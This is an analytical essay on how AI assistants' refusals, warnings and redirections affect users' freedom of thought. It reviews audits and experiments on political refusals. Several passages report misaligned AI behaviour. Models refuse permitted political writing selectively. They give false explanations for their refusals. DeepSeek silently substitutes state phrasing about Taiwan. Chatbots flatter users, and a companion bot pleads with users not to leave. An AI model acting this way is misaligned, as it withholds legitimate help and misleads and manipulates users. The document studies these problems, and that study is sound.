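Clark and Chalmers accept that another person can be part of someone's mind. They cite the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife Nell to supply them at crowded tournaments. If she had stayed home one year, he would have struggled without her, but her absence would not have been an assault on him. The comparison with an assistant is imperfect, because an assistant has no free time to protect and the user may have paid the company behind it for a service. The example still shows that something can be part of how a person thinks without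 that person having a right to its help every time.

An assistant's dispositions matter more when it answers than when it refuses. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the term "AI extenders", which Hernández-Orallo and Vold proposed in 2019 for tools that extend a person's abilities without needing automatic trust. It lists manipulation through the extender among the risks, along with dependency and the decline of the person's own abilities. A voter who trusted an assistant as Otto trusts his notebook would accept a slanted comparison of two candidates as readily as their own memory.

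## Do assistants refuse some political requests more than others?

The one-sided flyer refusal is an invented case, but several groups of researchers have tested whether real models behave this way. In the closest test, the Oversight Board sent the same seven requests in March 2026 to 10 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and published the results that July.

Two of the requests were for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical poem). Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether there were good reasons to protest against a government. The last two were for a justification of violence against the authorities and a satirical poem that depicted or endorsed such violence.

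The Board made these requests about 10 places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States either have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Each place had four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general, and the Board sent every request to every model five times. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced responses and the rest failed for technical reasons.

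| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or poem | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material involving violence | 94% | 92% |

Naming a restrictive country made the models more cautious only when a user wanted help criticising someone. Most models also refused flyers more often than poems.

When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to say that people should support permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to advise against protesting restrictive governments. This suggests caution more than sympathy for those governments. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, never said that anyone should support a restrictive government, and nearly always cited human rights as the reason. But for some authorities in each of the five restrictive places, it said there was no good reason to protest.

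### Strict models and selective models

The averages conceal large differences between models. These are the Board's figures for flyers and poems:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
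| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly 45% of requests about permissive places and 66% of those about restrictive ones.

A user could fairly call GPT-5.2 too strict, but on these figures it was not selective. Gemini 3 Pro refused fewer requests in total but was far more selective. A company could therefore reduce its refusals or make them fairer without doing both.

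Taiwan does not fit the pattern, because it protects speech strongly yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the 10 places. The models were therefore more likely to criticise at least one government that punishes its critics than to criticise Taiwan's. The difference was largest in Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, while Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five.

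The Board asked its questions only in English and from an Australian address. It used the interfaces meant for software developers, with the hosting services' extra filters switched off, and did not test the chat apps that most people know. Chat apps may give similar results, because Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) found similar refusal rates when they tried a small sample of controversial prompts both ways on eight models. A bigger limitation is that the two groups of countries differ in many ways besides their speech laws, so the results cannot show that the laws caused the gap.

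### False explanations

Models sometimes gave false reasons for refusing. When the Board asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, the model said it could not make such material about world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer against Xi Jinping, saying it does not produce protest flyers, but it also wrote every flyer requested against Trump and King Charles.

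As far as the Board could tell, these rules did not exist. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates the rest of its reply, by producing plausible text, so the explanation is poor evidence of what caused the refusal.

False explanations make the flyer case worse. A user who gets a refusal with no explanation may still wonder whether the assistant would help somebody else, but a user who is told that the rule covers every leader has a reason to stop wondering. The person best placed to complain about the double standard is then less likely to notice it.

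### Unannounced changes

Refusals can also change without warning. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built an audit system, AI Watchman, to track them. In the summer of 2025, the system repeatedly gave models the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and asked them to repeat the text. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused about 2.5% overall, but it refused 31% of pages on subjects that China censors, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

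Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion that it had repeated before, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues suggest that political pressure may have played a role but cannot establish it, and both increases involve only a few pages. At least one of the abortion refusals is unlikely to be due to chance, because GPT-4.1 refused the page "History of abortion" all 100 times they sent it again.

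AI Watchman also recorded doubtful explanations. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for 70% of its refusals. It gave this reason for the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, although it had repeated something longer in more than 380 cases.

Few people ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The most important result for freedom of thought was not an open refusal, so Dai and colleagues left it out of the rates. When asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead produced text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". The person who supplied the passage could see that the model had replaced it, but someone who only asked about Taiwan would have had nothing to compare the answer with.

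### Explaining a view and promoting it

The think tank The Future of Free Speech has run similar tests since early 2024, when Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt found that chatbots refused 40% of 140 prompts on controversial subjects. In a passage of their report quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, they describe the evidence for one-sided refusals, such as those about transgender women in sport, as anecdotal.

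Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ran a larger test in August and September 2025, giving 64 prompts to each of eight models. Acceptance rates had risen from 36% to 73% for Anthropic, from 46% to 91% for Google and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI. Across the eight models, they ranged from 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 to 100% for xAI's Grok 4. These rates measure how open a model is but do not show whether it refused both sides of an issue equally.

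Refusals depended heavily on whether a prompt asked for the arguments behind a position or for a Facebook post promoting it. The six American and French models always supplied the arguments, but GPT-5 accepted only 68% of requests for posts and Claude Sonnet 4 only 58%. Users of these models could therefore still learn the case for a disputed view, and what they lost was mainly help expressing it. Only the two Chinese models, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, refused to supply arguments, and every such refusal concerned a subject sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre. These refusals are more serious for freedom of thought because they limited what users could find out.

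### Newer models

Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, along with the older GPT-4o and four models from Chinese companies. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. One version was set in China, another in a foreign democracy and a third in an invented place.

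| Developer's country | Refusals, China | Refusals, foreign democracy | Refusals, invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |

This is stronger evidence of selective refusal than the Board's, because the requests were otherwise identical. It also shows that the problem persists in models newer than those the Board tested, at least where China is concerned.

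Half of the requests asked for help organising people, for example to sign a petition, and half only for help expressing an opinion. The American models refused 15.0% of the first kind and 0.5% of the second. Almost all their refusals concerned China, which implies that they refused nearly half of the requests to organise something there and only about 1% of the requests to express an opinion there. The difference was less sharp for the Chinese models, which still refused 42% of requests to express criticism of a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, those models avoided the task without openly refusing in 23% of answers, up from 2%, for instance by pointing users to official channels. A test that counted only open refusals would have missed these replies.

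Other recent studies find much smaller differences between countries. For *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, varying the nationalities involved. Swapping the American and Chinese sides changed refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points, and the slight bias was towards helping others take power from the United States. Many of these requests were about matters such as a rival at work, with nationality mentioned only incidentally. The two sets of results are compatible if models react to particular governments and to protest more than to nationality in general.

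*Poli-Bias* (2026), which used matched prompts about international conflicts, again shows that a model's overall refusal rate doesn't determine how often it refuses only one side. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen3.5-122B refused similar shares of the prompts outright (21% and 22%), but GPT-OSS-120B refused only one side in 4% of the pairs, compared with 18% for Qwen3.5-122B.

Refusals can also depend on who is asking. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave models a short biography of an imaginary user, followed by a survey question about politics. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined to answer 26% of the time when the user was conservative, 16% when liberal and 12% when ideologically neutral. GPT-6 Luna declined only 2.4% of the time, with no large difference between users. The model had to take a position to answer these questions, so a refusal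 withheld only its own opinion. Even so, it is hard to see why a user's politics should affect whether the model gives one.

### The effect on what gets written

The Board's average rates allow a rough estimate of how repeated refusals could affect the supply of political criticism. Suppose people make 1,000 requests for critical material about permissive governments and 1,000 about restrictive ones, and assume, for illustration, that 70% of those refused get the material some other way.

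| | About permissive governments | About restrictive governments | Restrictive share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Written at the first attempt | 860 | 660 | 43% |
| Written in the end | 958 | 898 | 48% |

Alternatives therefore remove most of the imbalance, as defenders of refusals would expect, but the result depends heavily on which assistants people can use. The restrictive share would fall to 33% if everyone had only Claude Sonnet 4, with its refusal rates of 16% and 59%, but would stay at 50% if everyone used Gemini 3 Flash.

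The calculation covers only the supply of critical material. Real demand is unlikely to be equal, and a flyer's readership can range from none to thousands. The calculation also cannot show that anyone's beliefs change, since the flyers' readers have other sources of information about Saudi Arabia or China. To make this an argument about freedom of thought, a critic would need evidence that the missing material would have reached people who had no good substitute for it.

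### Possible causes

The Board could not determine what caused the gap, and no single explanation fits all the evidence.

The law explains the Chinese models' refusals better than the American models' refusals. Chinese companies must follow their government's rules on political content, but a flyer against the king of Thailand is legal in Australia, where the Board's requests came from, and in the United States, where most of the servers were.

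Company policy doesn't explain this pattern well either. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt suggest that companies with a global audience may want to avoid content that is offensive in any region, but such a policy should have protected Trump and King Charles too. Two Google models also differed, with Gemini 3 Flash refusing no flyers or poems and Gemini 3 Pro refusing 30% of those about restrictive places. Deliberate training better explains the refusals to give opinions, because most models refused those requests at about the same rate regardless of the country.

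Training data could produce a gap that nobody intended. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models favour governments more when they answer in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though this comparison between countries is only a correlation. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from the same research. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that China is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said that the answer depends on the definition of democracy. The Board used only English, so this language effect cannot fully explain the gap. But models can learn from English text that Thailand punishes people who insult its king, and Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned such laws for almost every request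 about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. A similar association may explain the result for Taiwan, since so much writing about Taiwan is also about China.

Concern for users' safety would explain why models refuse requests for flyers more often than requests for poems, and requests for help with organising more often than requests for opinions. The Board's models advised against protesting against restrictive governments 232 times, and their reasoning mentioned "risk" in 57% of those cases, compared with 12% for permissive governments. This evidence is weak because a model's account of its reasons is unreliable. Safety is also a poor explanation for refusing to criticise Taiwan's president. It doesn't easily explain why the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government, either. Those refusals look more like a tendency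 to refuse help with any mobilisation.

### Can uneven refusals be fair?

Unequal refusal rates can be fair, but only if they reflect a relevant difference between the requests themselves. For example, an assistant may write a leaflet about the benefits of vaccines but refuse to write one claiming that vaccines cause infertility, because that claim is false.

Danger to the user could be such a difference. Someone who hands out a flyer against the country's king may go to prison in Bangkok but probably won't in London. But this reason does not apply to a user in Brisbane. Even in Bangkok, an adult may understand the danger better than the model and choose to accept it. An assistant that explained the risk and then wrote the flyer would leave that choice with the user.

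Refusing whatever is dangerous to say also has the perverse effect of giving the most protection to the governments that punish their critics most harshly. A company might still not want its product to contribute to someone's arrest. In that case, the assistant could give the danger as its reason for refusing, without claiming to treat every leader alike.

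## What do refusals do to the people who receive them?

When an assistant refuses to write a protest flyer, the user might write it alone, reword the request, try another assistant or drop the idea. They might also feel accused, or begin to doubt the opinion behind the flyer. Existing studies measure whether users carry on, how satisfied they are and how they feel, but no published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of a refusal on what people believe or on whether they look for the information elsewhere.

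### Giving up and trying again

The best evidence on behaviour comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*. Because a language model's replies are partly random, the same model may refuse one person's request and fulfil an almost identical one from another. For example, two people asked Vicuna-13b, an early open model, for the same violent speech in the style of a gangster. The model refused one, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation. Kireyev took advantage of this randomness by comparing many such conversations in public logs of 15 models from 2023 to 2025, adjusting statistically for differences in what people had asked.

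Thirteen of the comparisons were precise enough to interpret. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and in the other six it had no clear effect. Unadjusted comparisons would have exaggerated the effect. Users whom Koala-13b refused were 21 points less likely to continue, but the adjustment reduced that gap to 3 points, because people who send risky requests tend to leave early anyway.

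Most users who stayed after a refusal did not accept it. Leaving aside blank messages, 58% of their replies repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. With GPT-3.5, 41% of the follow-ups were blank messages, which make the model generate another response and often got it to produce what it had just refused.

The logs do not record whether someone who left found the answer elsewhere or gave up. They also come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts, and Kireyev analysed only requests that a moderation filter rated as at least slightly risky.

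### How wording changes the reaction

On the website Chatbot Arena, people see two models' replies to their question and vote for the better one. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, refusals that cited a technical limit won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Voters may have disliked the moral tone of the ethical refusals, but the two kinds of refusal also responded to different questions, which could explain some of the gap. A moderation filter did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

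Experiments that control the wording of refusals give clearer evidence. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) found in *As an AI language model, I cannot* that brief refusals without a reason frustrated people more than informative ones. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine having an innocent or a harmful motive for a request and to rate the reply. Flat refusals were rated worst. Partial answers, which gave general information without usable detail, produced less than half as much negative reaction.

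That result is a problem for treating satisfaction as a measure of respect for users. The partial answers in this experiment were deliberately vague and included no notice that anything had been left out. People preferred these answers, which were the hardest to recognise as refusals, to open refusals that offered related information.

Zheng and colleagues also came closest to measuring a change of judgement. How the model replied strongly predicted what participants thought was ethically appropriate, even after allowing for the motive. The researchers infer that a model's behaviour shapes people's ethical views, but participants may have called replies inappropriate because they disliked them. Participants were also judging the model's conduct rather than the subject of the request.

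Refusals seem to reduce people's satisfaction more than their trust. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with a mixture of correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, two or four refusals. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a short reason raised the score to 1.9 when the AI refused twice, but made no clear difference when it refused four times. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones. Yet refusals did not lower their overall opinion of the system, which included trust, or make its other answers seem more accurate. The AI refused because it lacked good information, and the questions avoided politics and religion, so a refusal that criticised the user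 might have a different effect.

### Being misread as a risk

Satisfaction scores miss much of what a refusal can mean to someone in distress. *Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 32 people in the United States who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

One man was chatting with a model about how alcohol affected him more as he got older. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt infantilised and began to worry about what would happen to the information he had shared. Another user, who was exploring the ritual use of a prayer, got the reply "I can't break curses for you".

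A woman who began confiding in ChatGPT after a parent died said that refusals made her feel ashamed. Unlike Zheng and colleagues' participants, she preferred blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because "You know when it's happening". She thought gentle changes of subject might suit newcomers, but she had learned to recognise them, and they made the assistant harder for her to trust.

What people did next also varied. One user switched to Gemini. Another was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. He lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, whereas the woman who felt ashamed avoided crisis lines because they might trace her or send the police. The professionals generally supported referrals, although one said that just giving a number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

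Six volunteers cannot show how common these experiences are, and only 13 of the users surveyed had received a refusal. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated example refusals 3.6 on average and professionals rated them 4.1, both close to neutral.

The complaint about generic referrals does fit how newer chatbots behave. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined replies to users who had mentioned suicidal thoughts and turned down outside help. Chatbots again urged these users to seek help in 8,818 replies, but asked what was stopping them in only 2% of those replies.

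### What PsychoSafe measures

In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) tried to design refusals that support the person as well as block the request. They wrote instructions for a model to decline warmly, offer a coping step based on established psychological methods, list sources of help and end on a hopeful note. The instructions cover suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. They tried these on Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model, and also trained a version of it to reply in this style without the instructions.

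| Measure, over 500 prompts | Ordinary instructions | PsychoSafe instructions | PsychoSafe training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined the request | 91% | 96% | 100% |
| Used a psychological method (1–5) | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Pointed to outside help | 65% | 95% | 100% |
| Relevance to the user's message (1–5) | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Overall score (0–100) | 71.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 |

Another AI model gave these marks, after the researchers had compared its verdicts with those of two human raters on 50 answers and found moderate to substantial agreement. The higher score means that the model followed the recipe more closely. No users took part, so the study couldn't measure whether anyone felt better or sought help. Barmina and colleagues say the scores are not direct evidence of user safety or clinical effectiveness. A list of helplines gets full marks on that measure even if the person reading it is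 afraid to call one.

Both versions had side effects similar to the unneeded helpline message. The trained model sometimes treated factual or harmless questions as crises, which helps explain its low score for relevance. The PsychoSafe instructions raised the refusal rate from 12% to 24% on a separate test of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Evidence from state censorship

No study of assistants has tracked users' beliefs after a refusal, so the nearest evidence comes from China's internet controls. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) ran a field experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them 18 months of free access to software that bypasses the controls. Access alone had little effect. Nearly half of these students never used the software, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

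Another group got the same access plus four months of encouragement, including newsletters and quizzes that rewarded them for finding answers in foreign news. These students kept reading it after the encouragement ended. They learned more about censored events and came to trust the government less, and these changes lasted.

*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) examines the opposite situation, in which people lost something they already used. China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Roughly half of its users in China stopped using it, but millions of people obtained software to get round the block. One such app rose from 1,229th to 6th in China's iPhone download rankings. Many of its new users then joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier, and began reading banned political pages on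 Wikipedia, although they had shown little interest in politics before. This was not a randomised experiment, and the protests may have prompted some of the new interest in politics, but the timing makes the block the likely cause of the rush for software.

Someone who receives an open refusal is more like the Instagram users than the students, because they already want something and know they haven't got it. They can also try another assistant without special software. But one unanswered question is a much smaller loss than an app people use every day, so they may not try very hard to get an answer elsewhere.

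The changes in the Beijing students' beliefs are a poor guide to the size of any effect from a refusal. Those students had lived with censored news for years and then spent months reading uncensored news, while a refusal usually withholds one answer from a person with many other sources. The comparison is closest for refusals that a government imposes on every legal assistant, as China does.

### Four ways a refusal could affect thinking

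The evidence is strongest for friction, the extra effort that a refusal adds. Some users in Kireyev's logs stopped after a refusal, and many Instagram users stopped when they had to install new software to continue. For assistants, though, the effect is modest and differs between models and groups of users.

Not knowing what is missing could do more harm, because people don't search for something they have never heard of. The Beijing experiment is good evidence that access alone is not enough, although some students may have known what was blocked and not cared. The evidence for AI assistants is indirect. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, warns that the model's answers can look complete even when they leave out key facts, but it did not test whether users were fooled. An open refusal at least shows users that something is missing, unless it comes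 with a false explanation like those the Oversight Board recorded.

Refusals could backfire by making people want the withheld material more or hold the disputed view more firmly. The Instagram block supports the first idea, though most of those users presumably wanted access to their photographs more than to censored political content. There is good evidence that refusals irritate chatbot users and lead them to try again, but none that refusals harden their opinions. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) examines psychological reactance, the urge to resist pressure, but in response to chatbot feedback on choices such as eating a salty meal.

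The most serious effect on freedom of thought would be self-censorship, where users stop raising certain subjects after repeated refusals, but this effect also has the weakest evidence. The man who mentioned alcohol became warier about what he shared. A psychologist in the same study said that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, the client may vow to tell her nothing more. Neither example shows that chatbot users avoid subjects over time. If users did, a company might see its refusal rate fall and conclude that the problem had gone away.

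### A trial that would test belief

Researchers could test these effects directly without answering any dangerous requests. They might pick a factual question on which many people are unsure, such as whether a past change in sentencing law reduced crime, and record what participants believe and how confident they are. Each participant would then put the question to an assistant, which would respond in one of five ways chosen at random:

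- a full answer
- a refusal with no reason
- a refusal explaining that the company has chosen not to cover the topic
- a refusal that criticises the question
- an answer about something unrelated

Participants could then browse the web freely for twenty minutes while software recorded what they looked up, with their consent. The researchers would measure participants' beliefs again that day and a month later.

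Comparing the refusals with the unrelated answer would isolate the effect of refusing itself, since neither group learns anything from the assistant. Comparing the refusals with the full answer would show what users lose. Opinions shift little after a single exchange, so the trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of a tenth of a standard deviation.

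Testing for self-censorship would take longer. Participants could use an assistant for several weeks, some of them randomly assigned to a version that often refused harmless questions on one subject. The researchers would then remove the refusals, tell everyone they had done so, and count how many people still avoided the subject. If half the participants had no other assistant during those weeks, the trial would also show how much access to alternatives matters.

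## When does a warning, redirection or moral comment become steering?

A refusal withholds help, whereas a warning, redirection or moral comment adds something to the conversation, usually because a company hopes the user will act differently. Some of these additions give users something to think about, while others may influence them without engaging their judgement much.

Philosophers have argued over this difference mainly in connection with nudges, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, quotes their definition, which says that a nudge predictably changes what people do without ruling out any of their choices or much changing their incentives. A cafeteria nudges its customers by putting salads at eye level and chips lower down, and an employer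 nudges its staff by enrolling them in a pension unless they opt out.

Defenders of nudges point out that people can still choose the option they were nudged away from. Critics such as Hausman and Welch answer that people can keep all their options and still lose some control over their own deliberation.

### What a nudge takes away

It is hard to say exactly what people lose when a nudge does them no harm. Enoch's *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* starts by dividing autonomy into two values, sovereignty (having the final say over what you do) and non-alienation (living by your own deep commitments). If Enoch gives in to a tempting dessert and breaks his diet, he acts against his commitments, though the final say was his. He loses that say if his son takes the dessert away, even though he keeps to the diet.

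Now suppose that Enoch keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon, and the cafeteria's owner helps him by moving it away from eye level. Enoch can still take the bacon, and by leaving it he does what he most deeply wants, so he has lost neither value. Yet he thinks something is missing, because full autonomy means living by your commitments because you chose to. Ideally, Enoch's own choice would be enough to explain why he left the bacon, but here the explanation has to include the owner. He compares this to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke.

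On this account, every effective nudge reduces autonomy, though often very little. This is true even in a cafeteria with a sign at the door announcing its nudges. But Enoch does not conclude that nudging is always wrong. He suggests that it is wrong when the nudger's relationship with the other person includes a duty not to influence them in that way, and even then other considerations can outweigh the duty.

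Telling Enoch that a dish contains bacon doesn't reduce his autonomy, because he uses the information in his own reasoning. That can change depending on how the information is delivered. If people trust deep voices, an employer who deliberately deepens her voice while giving her staff good reasons to save for retirement is partly persuading and partly nudging them.

### Good reasoning in someone else's service

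Parmer doubts that nudges have to damage reasoning at all. In his view they work through heuristics, simple rules for deciding on the basis of a few considerations. One such rule is to keep the default option if you don't know enough to choose, which is sensible when an expert picked the default. He proposes that a responsible nudge should meet three conditions:

- The rule it relies on is a good one for the situation.
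- The rule draws on the person's own view of what matters.
- The person can set the rule aside on seeing a reason to.

A nudge can meet all of these conditions and still be objectionable. Parmer imagines a grocer who puts his most profitable snacks by the entrance and better ones, at a similar price, by the tills. Many customers take the first snack that is good enough, and the grocer relies on this to sell them the worse one. Parmer calls this manipulation, even though the customers are choosing in a reasonable way. So a company can't fully defend a nudge by showing that its users were thinking clearly, because it also matters whose ends the nudge serves.

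### The defence that nudges only replace other influences

Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, argues that one defence of nudging excuses too much. The defence is that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and even an arrangement chosen to save time on restocking would influence customers. An owner who puts salads there therefore seems only to replace one influence with another of the same kind.

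He imagines cafeteria staff who spray a safe drug into the air, which gives customers a mild desire for the flavours of vegetables. Most people would think this wrongs the customers. But chemicals such as hormones, blood sugar and salt already influence what everyone wants to eat, so the spray also replaces one set of influences with another of the same kind.

Staff intend the spray to push customers in a new direction, but they also rearrange the salads to change what people choose. A defender of nudges therefore can't distinguish the two on those grounds. The defender might instead object that the spray interferes with the body. Douglas replies that the right to bodily integrity normally rests on deeper rights over one's own person, and critics accuse nudges of infringing those same rights.

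He leaves defenders with four options. They can accept the spray, admit that some ordinary nudges wrong people, find a difference that his argument doesn't rule out, or insist on a difference without explaining it. For AI assistants, admitting that some nudges wrong people is the most reasonable option, because it seems to matter whether someone intended the influence and what it pushes people towards.

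### Four kinds of intervention

An assistant steers a user when it moves them towards a result that somebody else has chosen, and their own assessment of the reasons has little influence on what they do. A good way to check is to ask, as Enoch does about the bacon, whether a good explanation of why the user acted would have to mention how the assistant influenced them.

| What the intervention does | Example | What would make it steering |
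|---|---|---|
| Supplies a reason | A warning that two medicines interact | Exaggerating the risk, or giving only the facts that point one way |
| Interrupts | A reminder to take a break | Making it hard to continue, or timing it to cut short certain subjects |
| Changes the subject | The number of a crisis line | Returning to it until the user gives up the original subject |
| Carries a judgement | A moral comment, a loaded word, the choice of what to mention first | Passing the judgement off as neutral, or hiding the case against it |

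One message can do several of these things. A crisis message supplies a phone number, interrupts, and changes the subject.

### Warnings

A true and relevant warning is the least like steering, because the user can check it and decide what to do about it. Companies and legislators also hope warnings will protect users from other kinds of influence.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether that hope holds for sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In their preregistered experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat: a statement that the chatbot was AI, that statement plus a warning that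 it might agree with them "even when you are wrong", or both of these plus a warning that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything. The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less and think it slightly less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But no banner clearly changed how far people thought they had been in the right, or whether they meant to apologise or make amends. The experiment was not precise enough to rule out a small benefit. The stronger banners could have reduced people's belief that they were right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

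Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the banners did not change. People also tend to think a bias affects others more than themselves. By contrast, research on fact-checkers' labels finds that they do reduce belief in false content. These labels identify a particular claim to doubt, while a general banner leaves users to work out which parts of a friendly conversation to discount. So a specific warning about a medicine may well work where a general warning about the assistant does not.

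### Reminders

Since August 2025, ChatGPT has interrupted some long sessions with a pop-up. OpenAI's published wording begins "Just checking in" and includes the question of whether "this is a good time for a break". The buttons below it are marked "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". According to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, users have to select "Keep chatting" to continue.

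The pop-up can break a train of thought, but users can dismiss it with one click, and it shows them a fact they may not have noticed. It would become steering if the button were hard to find, or if reminders came sooner in conversations that the company would like to end. Parmer's worry about the designer's ends applies only weakly here. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that OpenAI measures success by return visits rather than session length, so a reminder that lets users leave satisfied may also serve the company. But unlike the grocer's customers, users do not end up with something worse.

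On some companion apps, a reminder would have to compete with pressure to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people who said goodbye to a chatbot got replies such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The defence that a nudge only replaces another influence is strongest when the other influence is a plea like that. Enoch still thinks that explaining the manipulation to people would respect them more than a counter-nudge would. A company that controls both messages could more simply remove the plea.

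Evidence on whether reminders work comes mostly from the debate over laws that make chatbots remind users that they are talking to an AI. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper, which argues that such reminders could worsen distress in people who are already isolated, but that careful wording and timing could make them useful in some contexts. MSUToday (2026) cites several studies in which people became strongly attached to a chatbot even though they knew it was not human. The failure of the plain AI banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment fits the argument that reminders may be ineffective.

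None of this shows whether break reminders work, because they are about time, not what the user is talking to. Reminders that users click past may be irritating, but they don't steer anyone.

### Redirections and the helpline message

In the helpline case, a user is writing about grief for a parent, the assistant inserts a crisis line number, and the user stops writing. If the number made them realise they would like to talk to a person, the message gave them an option and they took it. If they stopped because every reply came back to the helpline, the assistant steered them away from the subject, even though it never refused to discuss it. Giving the number once and then responding properly to what the user wrote is not steering.

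The message could also affect how users think of themselves. A crisis number implies that the reader may be in danger, and someone who trusts the assistant might start to see ordinary sadness as a symptom. The assistant could avoid implying this by saying that it shows the number whenever death comes up, if that is true.

Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to send crisis messages too freely. That alone doesn't make the messages manipulative, because seeing an unnecessary hotline number doesn't lead a user to a worse choice. A company would come closer to the grocer's trick if it used crisis messages to end legally risky conversations while presenting the messages as concern for the user.

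It is unclear whether crisis referrals change what people do, even though companies rely on them. Neither the interviews in *Beyond the Single Turn* nor the PsychoSafe tests measured how many people call a number that an assistant gives them, or whether calling helps.

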